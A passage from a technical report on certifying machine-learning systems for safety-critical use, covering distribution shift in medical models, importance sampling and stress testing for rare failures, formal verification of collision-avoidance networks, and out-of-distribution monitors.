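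A search through so many images could find a reversal by chance, so the researchers checked the result on models that had played no part in the search. Random subsets still showed a strong positive correlation. In another dataset the search found a reversal in only 6% of the images, so large reversals are not automatic. But the researchers did not hold out images as they did models, so it is less certain that the pattern would recur in new patients. An authority should therefore ask for results by diagnosis and patient group, since the overall correlation can be strong even when it is reversed in most of the data.

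### Medical models in new hospitals

Some of the clearest evidence about real shifts comes from hospitals. In an early study, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). On new patients from those two sources, its AUC was 0.931, meaning it had a 93.1% chance of scoring a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it. On patients in Indiana, its AUC was 0.815.

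The network could predict pneumonia fairly well just by recognising which hospital an image came from. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images, so ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained to recognise the source of an image was right more than 99.9% of the time for both hospitals. The researchers then built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well on images from Indiana as on images from the training hospitals. When one rate was ten times the other, it scored higher on images from the training hospitals but no higher on those from Indiana.

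The AUC of 0.931 was too high because it included comparisons between patients of different hospitals, so the fall to 0.815 in Indiana probably does not show the loss of skill in a new place that people often read into it. The same network's AUC was 0.805 within Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 within NIH alone, so it did no worse in Indiana than inside either of its own hospitals. The Indiana figure is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.745 to 0.885, because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia.

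A more recent case is the Epic Systems software that hundreds of American hospitals use to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for the first version. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, pooled the outside tests and found an AUC of 0.65, with individual sites ranging from 0.54 to 0.72.

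Epic then released a second version that each hospital can tune on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems after each had tuned the model.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
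| Cut-off score that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged visits with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The second version beat the first at every site, but a hospital still could not use another's cut-off. With Emory's cut-off of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. The researchers set each site's cut-off from its own results to compare the sites at equal sensitivity, which is reasonable for research. A certifier would have to set the cut-off before testing, perhaps from the hospital's older records.

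The last row also matters. On Epic's advice, the study left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, before a blood count was available. Counting them as missed lowers Michigan's 60% to about 42%. Because each hospital tunes its own copy, a certificate for "the sepsis model" would cover a different model at each site.

Other medical studies find losses in performance, though some are small. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* found lower performance at outside hospitals in all six studies it reviewed. In one, the share of healthy patients correctly cleared fell from 94% to 70%, while in another, accuracy fell only from 92.3% to 91.1%. In *Stage-driven mortality and clinical risk stratification among lung cancer patients in Dhaka*, holding out each of four hospitals in turn lowered the AUC of a simple model of deaths from 0.769 to 0.753. *Imaging-Based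 AI for Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Esophageal Cancer* reports that from 2019 to 2026, results inside the developers' hospitals rose slightly while results outside them trended down.

### Carrying test results across a shift

Sometimes an applicant can estimate performance in new conditions from old test results. Importance weighting does this for a covariate shift, in which only the mix of inputs changes. Each test input x gets a weight:

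w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

The weight is the number of times more common the input is in the new conditions. Let Lᵢ be 1 if the system got test i wrong and 0 if it got it right. The estimated error rate in the new conditions is then

(1/n) · Σ w(xᵢ) · Lᵢ

This works because p_old(x) · w(x) = p_new(x), so the weighted old inputs have the same mix as the new ones.

The detector from the first section was tested on 1,000 images, 20 of which show night scenes. If half of all images in use will be at night, each night image gets a weight of 0.5/0.02 = 25, and each day image gets 0.5/0.98, or about 0.51. If the detector got one image of each kind wrong, its estimated error rate is (25 + 0.51)/1,000, or 2.55%. That equals its true error rate, but the estimate depends heavily on the few night images. A second night error would double it to about 5%. With no night errors, which would happen about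 a third of the time, it would be only 0.05%. A common measure of the information left after weighting, (Σw)²/Σw², is about 78 here, so the 1,000 weighted images provide about as much information as 78 unweighted ones.

Conformal prediction makes a system return a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 80%. The developer scores each labelled example in a set not used in training. The score can be 1 minus the probability that the network assigned to the correct label. The developer then chooses a cut-off q so that slightly more than 80% of these scores are at or below it. For a new image, the system returns every label with a score of at most q. The guarantee holds if the new images come from the same distribution as the examples.

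In 2019 the statistician Ryan Tibshirani and three colleagues extended this method to covariate shift by weighting the scores. For a new input x, q is the smallest score that satisfies

(sum of w(xᵢ) over examples with a score of at most q) ≥ 0.8 · (sum of all w(xᵢ) + w(x))

The extra w(x) allows for the new input, whose own score nobody knows yet.

Suppose a system needs an 80% guarantee and has ten example images, eight taken by day and two at night, and the night images have the highest scores, 0.6 and 0.9. Without weights, the cut-off q must cover at least 0.8 × 11 = 8.8 examples, so it covers nine, and q is 0.6. Now suppose each night image has four times the weight of a day image. The examples weigh 8 + 8 = 16 in total, and a new night image brings this to 20. The cut-off must cover 0.8 × 20 = 16, which takes all ten examples, so q rises to 0.9 and the system returns more labels. A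 90% guarantee would require covering 18, more than the examples' total weight, so the system would have to return every possible label. That set always contains the correct label but does nothing to narrow the options. The 80% is also only an average, so the correct label might be in the set 95% of the time by day and 65% at night.

Both methods need the ratio w(x) to be known and finite. For a recorded condition such as day or night, the applicant can calculate it from counts. For whole images, nobody knows either probability, so developers usually estimate the ratio by training a classifier to tell old images from new ones. If the classifier succeeds almost every time, the two sets hardly overlap and the weights become useless. That is the situation in Zech and colleagues' study, where a network could identify the hospital from nearly any X-ray. If some new inputs could never have occurred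 in the old test, their ratio is infinite, and the weighted error rate omits them without warning. Weighting can therefore help when a hospital has more elderly patients than the test did, but not when its scanner produces images unlike any in the test.

### How these tests mislead

Repeated use can spoil even a well-designed test set. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a network on the same 1,000 sealed images, each version has a true accuracy of 90%, and their errors are unrelated. The best version will typically score about 91.8%, nearly two points above its true accuracy. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) accepts that a developer may evaluate several models on the test data but warns that, without careful control, this invalidates guarantees about new data. An assessor could limit the number of attempts and return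 only a pass or a fail. A public benchmark such as WILDS can't serve as a sealed set, because developers have been able to tune their methods to it for years.

Leakage, in which information about the test cases gets into training, is harder to notice. The same patient may have several X-rays, so when Zech and colleagues split the Mount Sinai and NIH data, they kept each patient's images on the same side. The Indiana data had no patient identifiers, and for the pneumonia test the researchers kept all of it out of training. An applicant who randomly split data without patient identifiers could not rule out having the same patient on both sides.

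Applicants also have an incentive to choose shifts that are easy to make. A developer can apply fog effects to existing photographs in an afternoon, but may need months to get data from a new hospital. The authority should therefore choose, or at least approve, the shifts based on where customers will use the system.

Robustness to some shifts does not establish robustness to others, so a certificate should name the shifts tested, for example "new hospitals in the same country that use these scanner models", and give the result for each. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* provides an example. Ordinary fine-tuning, which is further training on a specific task, raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet from 68.3% to 81.3%, but its average over four shifted versions of ImageNet barely changed, from 59.5% to 59.1%. Within that average, accuracy rose by 9.8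 points on newly collected photographs and fell by 6.4 points on artistic renderings, so a developer who tested on only one of these could have reported a large gain or a large loss.

### When the training data include much of the web

All these designs assume that someone knows what data the network was trained on. OpenAI has not released the images it used to train CLIP, for example, so an assessor cannot check how many resemble the test images. In the ImageNet comparison, "familiar" means only that an image resembles the data used for fine-tuning. The network may have been trained on thousands of sketches and paintings before fine-tuning.

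The animal photographs show how much the meaning of "unfamiliar" depends on the last stage of training. Before fine-tuning, CLIP scored 8.7 on the "familiar" cameras and 11.0 on the "unfamiliar" ones, because it had not yet trained on either set for this task. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the scores to 47.2 and 35.6. CLIP scored higher on the familiar cameras only after it had trained on them.

Training on web-scale data often helps, but an authority cannot assume that it will. Miller and colleagues found that pretraining on other data changed the relation between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data for the animal photographs, left it the same for the satellite images, and did not make accuracy at Camelyon17's new hospital more predictable. Olawale Salaudeen argues in Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* that standard training on very large datasets does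 not guarantee accuracy in use, because a network can still rely on shortcuts.

An assessor can avoid exact duplicates of training images by using data recorded after pretraining ended and never published. These images may still resemble the training data, because a new photograph of an ordinary stop sign looks much like millions of older ones. To test on data unlike the training data, the assessor has to include something rarely found on the web, such as the output of a new type of sensor.

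## Searching for rare failures and proving their absence

A test set contains only what someone has collected, and a system that rarely fails will pass nearly all of it. Some failures have hardly any real examples to collect. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, put the rate of mid-air collisions for jet airliners at about one per 650 million flight hours. Engineers therefore look for rare failures in simulators, which can run millions of dangerous situations without hurting anyone. For some neural networks, they can also prove that a particular failure cannot happen.

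### Why plain simulation is wasteful

Plain simulation, also called Monte Carlo simulation, draws each situation at its natural frequency and counts the failures. If a system fails with probability μ, then n runs produce about nμ failures, and chance typically moves that count by about √(nμ) either way. The relative error is therefore

√(nμ) / (nμ) = 1 / √(nμ)

Estimating a failure probability μ by direct simulation with a relative error of 10% requires about 100 observed failures. If μ is 10⁻⁶, that takes 10⁸ runs, or about 32 years on one computer at ten seconds per run. *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023), a set of slides from NASA's Ames Research Center, calls direct simulation of rare failures inefficient and inaccurate.

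Importance sampling makes the dangerous situations common in the simulator and then corrects the result. Let p(x) be the natural probability of situation x, and let f(x) be 1 if the system fails in it and 0 if it doesn't. The failure probability is

μ = Σ p(x) · f(x)

Multiplying and dividing by another distribution, q(x), changes nothing:

μ = Σ q(x) · (p(x) / q(x)) · f(x)

Engineers can therefore draw n situations from q and count each failure as p(x)/q(x) of a failure:

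μ ≈ (1/n) · Σ (p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)) · f(xᵢ)

These weights work like the ones that carry test results across a covariate shift, except that here the engineers choose the artificial mix themselves.

Suppose a robotaxi meets deep water on a fast road on one trip in 100,000, fails to stop in 10% of those cases, and never fails otherwise. Its failure probability per trip is 10⁻⁶. If the engineers put deep water into every simulated trip, they must weight each failure by 10⁻⁵ to correct for how rare deep water is on real trips. In 900 runs they should see about 90 failures, which gives an estimate of (90/900) × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁶. The standard deviation of the count is √(900 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 9, or 10% of 90. Reaching the same precision would take about 10⁸ runs if deep water appeared only as often as it does on real trips.

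The weight of 10⁻⁵ is based on an assumption about how often the car meets deep water. If the car really meets it on one trip in 10,000, the true failure probability is 10⁻⁵, but the estimate is still 10⁻⁶. A million runs would reduce the random error to 0.3% and leave the estimate ten times too low. Plain simulation has the same weakness because it simulates floods at the assumed frequency. Finding the mistake requires records of real weather and roads.

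The method also requires q to give a nonzero probability to every situation in which the system can fail. Every simulated trip in the example includes deep water, so a failure on a dry road can never appear. The engineers could simulate some trips with conditions at their natural frequencies, but a few hundred of those would almost certainly miss a one-in-a-million failure. To use importance sampling well, they need to know roughly which situations cause failures.

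### Finding the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) explain in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that a search that ignores probability will find crashes that no design could avoid, because an oncoming car can always swerve into a driverless car's lane at the last moment.

At each time step of a simulation, a search program chooses the disturbances, such as a gust, a sensor error or a manoeuvre by another aircraft. Its reward is the logarithm of the probability of what it chose, with a large penalty if the run ends without a failure. Over many runs, the program learns by reinforcement learning which choices lead to a high total reward. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the failure with the highest total is the most likely one. For example, a collision that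 needs three sensor errors, each with a probability of 0.1, scores 3 · ln 0.1 = −6.9. This ranks higher than a collision that needs a single swerve with a probability of 0.00001, which scores −11.5.

Lee and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of partial sequences. The search mostly runs branches that have scored well, but also runs some it has hardly tried. The simulator can remain a black box because the search program only has to choose seeds for the simulator's random number generator. For aircraft, *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines a failure as two planes passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other.

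The team applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X during its development and reported the most likely near-collisions to the developers. A variant runs two systems side by side and searches for cases in which only the new one fails. An authority could ask for this comparison after a software update. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (Moss, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reports that the method found more failures, and more likely ones, than the baseline methods did.

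The most likely failure can be a small part of the total risk. If one failure sequence has a probability of 10⁻⁷ and a thousand others have 10⁻⁹ each, the others together are ten times as likely. Adaptive stress testing helps engineers decide what to fix, but an authority that has set a maximum failure rate needs an estimate of the total probability of failure.

### Approaching a rare failure in stages

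Subset simulation, which Siu-Kui Au and James Beck published in 2001, estimates the total probability of failure. It needs a measure of how close each simulation run came to failure, such as the smallest distance between two aircraft.

1. Engineers run 1,000 simulations at natural frequencies and keep the 100 in which the aircraft came closest, perhaps within 3,000 feet. The chance of coming that close is about 0.1.
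2. They make small random changes to those 100 runs to produce 900 more. An acceptance rule keeps the natural frequencies correct among runs that come within 3,000 feet, and rejects any change that takes a run outside that distance.
3. They keep the closest 100 of the new 1,000, perhaps within 2,000 feet, and repeat the process until at least a tenth of the runs are failures.

The failure probability is the product of the fractions. Six stages with a fraction of 0.1 each give a probability of 10⁻⁶ after 1,000 + 5 × 900 = 5,500 runs. The error would be about 23% if the runs were independent, but it is larger in practice because each new run resembles an old one. An error of 10% would take at least 30,000 runs. The flood example took far fewer, 900, but here the engineers did not have to know where the failures were.

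The method depends on how closeness to failure is measured. Distance works for aircraft because they usually come near each other before they collide. But if a camera network mistakes still water for wet asphalt, the runs just before the mistake may look safe, and the stages may lead the search away from the mistake.

### Training the traffic to cause crashes

Driving is harder to search because many vehicles act at once over thousands of time steps, almost none of which matter. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues combined importance sampling with reinforcement learning to deal with this.

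Recorded driving gives the natural probability of each manoeuvre by the surrounding vehicles, and simulated vehicles normally follow these probabilities. At selected moments, a neural network raises the probability that the most dangerous vehicle nearby makes a hostile move, such as cutting in. If the natural probability of a cut-in is 1 in 10,000 and the network raises it to 1 in 10, a crash that follows counts as a thousandth of a crash, which is the natural probability divided by the raised one. The weight of a whole test is the product of these ratios over all its time steps.

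Ordinary reinforcement learning failed to train such a network because uneventful steps far outnumbered the few that mattered. The researchers therefore estimated the risk of a crash within a short time, such as one second, at every step. They deleted the steps without appreciable risk, joined the rest together and trained only on those. In an experiment that aimed only to cause crashes, this removed 99.3% of the steps. The network then learned the task, while the same algorithm made no progress on the full data. To estimate crash rates, they instead used a reward that penalises crashes with large weights, because large weights make the estimate erratic.

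The table shows the number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, at 90% confidence. The speed-ups for the two tracks are calculated from the published test counts.

| Setting | Natural traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
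| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

The evidence is best for the two-lane highway, where the researchers also ran 234 million tests in natural traffic and the two crash rates agreed within the precision of the tests. But the natural rate of 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ implies only about 37 crashes in those tests, too few to compare individual types of crash well. Nobody ran the 25 million natural tests on the tracks. If a rare crash with a large weight did not occur in the 156 track tests, both the estimate and its apparent error would be too small.

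The counts also exclude the simulations used to train the traffic, though the researchers reused that traffic on a second driving system and still gained a factor of about 1,000. The method varied only moving vehicles and road layout, which is a more important limit for certification. It could not have found Waymo's trouble with floods, because the simulated world had no weather.

Later work tries to make such sampling more adaptable. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) deletes uneventful steps in the same way, but from tests that adapt to the vehicle. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer argue in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) that earlier importance sampling does not scale to long sequences of decisions, and they let the sampling depend on the current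 state. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes a sequence that would suit an assessor: finding the likely failure region, aiming the tests there, and then certifying a failure probability.

### Showing that a simulator is credible

All of these probabilities describe the simulated world. For example, the robotaxi brakes on a wet road at 40 mph after a half-second delay. If the simulator assumes braking at 4 m/s², the car stops in 49 metres, but it needs 55 metres if the real road allows only 3.5 m/s². When the water comes into view between 49 and 55 metres ahead, the simulation shows a safe stop where the real car would drive into the water.

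A manufacturer can show that a simulator is credible by repeating real tests in it and comparing results such as stopping distance and the range at which the sensors detect an obstacle. The manufacturer should set the acceptable difference beforehand and state the conditions in which the comparison holds. It should also account for any remaining uncertainty in the result, for example by running the wet-road tests at both braking rates. A change to the simulator or the car may require new comparisons.

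A simulator's good match with ordinary driving is weak evidence that it is accurate in the extreme situations that importance sampling selects. The manufacturer should therefore reproduce some of the simulated failures and near misses on a track. The near misses matter because an optimistic simulator can show a near miss where the real car would fail. Feng and colleagues avoided part of the problem by testing a real car on a track among virtual vehicles. The brakes and tyres were real, but a test with virtual vehicles gives little evidence about whether the sensors would detect real ones.

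The United Nations' draft rules for automated driving, UNECE's *ADS* (2026), require manufacturers to combine virtual, track and real-world testing. Manufacturers must demonstrate the credibility of all three, including the whole chain of simulation tools, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The accompanying UNECE *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) covers confirmatory tests during the assessment and frameworks for judging simulations. The drafters relied less on strict test methods and pass marks than on the manufacturer's safety case and management, so the assessor will probably have to judge how closely simulated results must match real ones.

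### Proving a property for a whole region

A search can miss a failure however long it runs, but a verification tool for neural networks can sometimes rule one out. The engineer specifies a region of inputs and a condition that the output must meet for every input in that region. For example, the network must never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. The tool then proves that the condition holds, returns an input that violates it (a counterexample), or runs out of time.

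A network with two neurons is enough to show the method. Each neuron applies the function ReLU(z), which equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The network takes one input, x, and computes

h₁ = ReLU(x),  h₂ = ReLU(−x),  y = h₁ + h₂

The claim is that y stays below 1.5 for every x from −1 to 1. Testing a thousand values of x would leave infinitely many untested. The tool instead passes the whole range through the network, one layer at a time.

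| Range of x | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

The first row doesn't prove the claim, because its upper bound on y is 2. That bound is too loose because h₁ reaches 1 only when x is 1, and h₂ only when x is −1, so they can't both be 1. The tool therefore branches, splitting the range at zero, where the neurons switch on or off. It finds that y is at most 1 in each half, which proves the claim for every x in the range. If the claim had been that y stays below 0.9, the tool could have returned x = 1 as a counterexample.

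Many current tools would not need a split here, because they bound each neuron with a straight line instead of a number. Over this range, h₁ is at most (1 + x)/2 and h₂ is at most (1 − x)/2. When the tool adds these, x cancels and the upper bound on y is 1.

Branching takes far more computation in larger networks. With 300 neurons that could each be on or off, there are up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. The tool in *Reluplex* (2017) avoids most of them. It temporarily allows a neuron's output to be inconsistent with its input, then repairs the inconsistency, and splits into cases only if it has repaired the same neuron five times. Splitting on about 10% of the neurons was often enough to settle the rest. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) presents a framework for convolutional networks, which are commonly used on images.

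### What the collision-avoidance proofs cover

Reluplex was tested on 45 networks for ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft. Each network has five inputs and 300 neurons and recommends whether to turn.

The tool settled 166 of 171 questions, with 130 proofs and 36 counterexamples, and ran out of time on the other five. For example, it proved that 42 networks never advise "clear of conflict" in a defined set of encounters with an aircraft straight ahead. One group of 41 proofs took about 110 hours. Of the counterexamples, 35 concerned a single property, which required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-rated advice when the other aircraft is distant and slow. The researchers later judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks are biased towards repeating their previous advice. An assessor therefore has to examine the property as carefully as the proof.

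A proof about a single piece of advice also doesn't show that the aircraft will stay apart. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed whole encounters, with the networks giving new advice every second. They made the task easier for the system by assuming perfect sensors, instant compliance with the advice and another aircraft that flies straight at constant speed. They worked backwards from every possible near-collision to check whether an encounter could lead to it.

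Within about a minute, the researchers found encounters that led to near-collisions. In one, the aircraft was already moving out of the other's path when the networks turned it back. The researchers then limited the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and used a version of the system that rounds its inputs to a grid. In 32 minutes, they proved that this version had no near-collisions at the one-second checks. The original system could still fail at 964 feet per second.

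Bak and Tran also ran 150 million random simulations with both aircraft at the same altitude. These found near-collisions, but none in which the aircraft's own speed was above 452 feet per second. The backward analysis found one at 882 feet per second, so an authority would have been wrong to treat the absence of near-collisions above 452 in the simulations as proof of safety. Lee and colleagues note that search can handle much larger systems than proof but usually cannot show that no failures exist. The proof does rule out near-collisions between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, but it doesn't apply if the other aircraft turns or a pilot reacts late.

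### How far verification tools have come

Researchers compare their verification tools in a yearly competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports eleven. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with branching and settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. The table gives some of its results.

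| Task | Parameters in the network | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu advice | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft components | 60,000–262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Small photographs, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Large photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small photographs (vision transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

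Three tools settled all the ACAS Xu questions with a limit of about two minutes each, while Reluplex had needed hours or days for some. How hard a network is to verify depends on more than its size. VGG16 is by far the largest in the table, but some of its questions involve changing only one pixel. Vision transformers are much smaller but contain more complicated operations. The traffic-sign result should worry a carmaker, because the winning tool found misleading changes to most of the images and could not prove any image safe.

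Eight of the thirteen tools returned at least one wrong verdict or failed to supply a valid counterexample, including the winner, which did so once. ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer questions but gave ten incorrect results on other tasks. The α,β-CROWN team, which designed the vision-transformer task, warns that the task may not expose false proofs because the team removed most images with known counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, came second overall and had no incorrect results.

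Rounding is a further difficulty because many tools reason about exact numbers, while the network runs on a computer that rounds. An answer very close to the limit can therefore change with the software. Reluplex did not guarantee its results against rounding errors. The competition's organisers want tools eventually to produce proofs that other software can check, and an authority has good reason to want the same.

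### Why "every image containing a pedestrian" is not a region

A verification tool takes the region to be checked as a set of constraints on the inputs. For a collision-avoidance adviser, an engineer can write that the distance is below some number of feet and the speed lies between two limits. For a camera network, the inputs are pixel values, and nobody knows which constraints pick out the images that contain a pedestrian. A program that could correctly decide this for every image would be a perfect pedestrian detector, and the carmaker could install it in place of the network. If the program missed some pedestrians, the proof would not cover the images that contain them.

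Engineers can write down a small region around one photograph. In the vision-transformer task, each of an image's 3,072 colour values may change by 1/255, one level on the usual scale. Such a region can contain about 10¹⁴⁶⁶ images, but they all look the same to a person. A pedestrian who takes one step to the side changes many pixels by much more. Another task in the competition allows the camera to move, but only by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre.

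A generative network can partly get around this. One competition task uses a network that generates a road scene from five numbers, one for the distance to the vehicle ahead and four for the surroundings. The tool can then check small ranges of those numbers instead of pixels. The winner proved 8 of the 21 properties and found counterexamples to 12. A carmaker could build a similar generator for pedestrians, but a proof would cover only the images the generator can produce. The carmaker would again have to test whether those include a person in a costume or one half hidden behind a van.

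Proof is more useful in the parts of a robotaxi whose inputs are named quantities, such as the distance to an obstacle. Engineers might prove that the planning software orders braking whenever the detector reports an obstacle within the stopping distance. They would still need tests and searches to find cases where the detector fails to report a pedestrian.

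## Detecting unfamiliar conditions in operation and falling back

A robotaxi will eventually meet something that no test contained, however thoroughly the applicant tests and searches. A run-time monitor checks during operation whether the system is still reliable. The fallback is what the system does when it is no longer reliable, such as stopping or handing over to a person. An authority needs evidence about both, because a car can detect a hazard and still drive on, as Waymo's did at a flooded road in San Antonio.

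### Three monitors

An operational design domain (ODD) monitor compares measured conditions with the ranges in the ODD. An input monitor, usually called an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, checks whether the input resembles the training data. An output monitor checks whether the network's output is plausible. The hypothetical cases below show why a robotaxi needs all three.

| Case | ODD monitor | Input monitor | Output monitor |
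|---|---|---|---|
| The car reaches 46 mph on an ordinary street | Alarm | None | None |
| Firefighting foam covers the street | None | Alarm | None |
| A pedestrian disappears from the network's output for a tenth of a second | None | None | Alarm |
| Still water from a burst main looks like wet asphalt | None | None | None |

Only the operational design domain (ODD) monitor detects that the car is too fast, because a single camera image doesn't show its speed. The sample ODD doesn't list foam, and "clear road" is a plausible answer, but the image differs from the training images. The pedestrian is an ordinary sight in ordinary conditions, but people don't vanish and reappear. In the last case, the image resembles the many wet streets in the training data, and the network steadily reports a clear road. The ODD mentions standing water, but the monitor relies on the same network to detect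 it.

Hodge and colleagues describe a related gap, in which a developer may choose the training settings that give the best overall score and end up with a network that never learned one traffic sign. Because that sign is inside the ODD and in the training data, only an output monitor might catch the mistake.

The ODD monitor is the easiest to build, since engineers can write each check as an inequality. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) does this for a self-parking car, with limits on light, rain, fog and speed. Its software uses the current readings to estimate how likely the car's object detector is to work correctly. The paper also refines the limits by fitting rules to simulated runs. As printed, two of these rules conflict. For a car driving at 60 km/h in dry weather, in the same light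 and fog, one rule puts the car outside the ODD and the other puts it inside. An assessor should check learned rules like these before a monitor uses them.

### How a detector scores an input

Most OOD detectors reuse a trained classifier. The classifier first reduces an image x to a list of numbers called features, φ(x). From these it computes one number per class, zₖ, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities:

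pₖ = e^(zₖ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

The simplest detector uses the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is the largest pₖ. A low value suggests an unfamiliar image. The energy score uses the logits directly, and a high value suggests an unfamiliar image:

E(x) = −ln Σₖ e^(zₖ)

Suppose one image has the logits 6, 2 and 0, and another has 2, −2 and −4. The gaps between the logits are the same, so both images have an MSP of 0.98. Their energies are −6.02 and −2.02, so the second image is less familiar by the energy score.

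The Mahalanobis distance uses the features. Let μ_c be the average features of class c in the training data, and let S be the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary within a class and how they vary together:

M(x) = min over c of (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

Dividing by the usual variation makes a small but unusual difference count more than a large but ordinary one. If one feature typically varies by 1 and an unrelated feature by 0.1, an image 2 away from the class average on the first scores (2/1)² = 4, while an image 0.5 away on the second scores (0.5/0.1)² = 25.

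### Thresholds and benchmark results

To turn a score into an alarm, the developer runs the detector on familiar images held back from training and sets the threshold so that the detector flags an acceptable share of them, often 5%. This step requires no unfamiliar images.

Papers usually report two measures. The AUROC is the AUC described earlier, the chance that a random unfamiliar image gets a more suspicious score than a random familiar one. It averages over all thresholds, although a car in service uses only one. The false-positive rate at 95%, or FPR@95, is measured at a single threshold, but researchers define it in two ways. Some set the threshold so that the detector flags 95% of unfamiliar images, and report the share of familiar images it wrongly flags. Others set it so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar images, and report the share of unfamiliar images it misses. An assessor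 has to find out which definition an applicant used.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) reports how often 21 detectors missed images that should belong to none of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The table gives the best results for the paper's most accurate network.

| Unfamiliar images | AUROC | Missed when 5% of familiar images are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | 0.998 | 1.2% |
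| NINCO, a set checked for familiar objects | 0.967 | 16.9% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 0.842 | 65.0% |

At this threshold, the detector misses nearly two thirds of the unfamiliar images, despite an AUROC of 0.842. Fi-ImageNet-1k is hard by design. Its 655 images, such as a small freshwater fish labelled as an electric ray, were in ImageNet by mistake, so people had already confused them with familiar classes. Some older sets look harder than they are because they contain familiar objects. Removing those images from eleven sets lowered the average share missed from 22.6% to 12.2%. All these figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers picked the best detector for each set after seeing the results.

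The choice of detector also depends on the network. The appendix of *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* gives these average AUROCs over five sets of unfamiliar images. Mahalanobis++ scales the features to the same length before computing the Mahalanobis distance.

| Network | MSP | Energy | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 0.894 | 0.904 | 0.945 |
| ResNet-50, older training recipe | 0.811 | 0.836 | 0.849 |
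| ResNet-50, newer training recipe | 0.775 | 0.525 | 0.876 |
| MobileNetV3-L | 0.804 | 0.829 | 0.720 |

The two ResNet-50 networks have the same design, but the energy score works fairly well on one and performs close to chance on the other. The authority should therefore ask for a new test of the detector whenever a developer retrains the network, even if the network's accuracy has improved.

Detectors can perform worse outside image classification. *MOOD* (2026) covers 264 settings in which a model predicts the properties of materials. For every detector that had not trained on unfamiliar examples, the median AUROC was within 0.01 of chance.

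### Why most alarms are false

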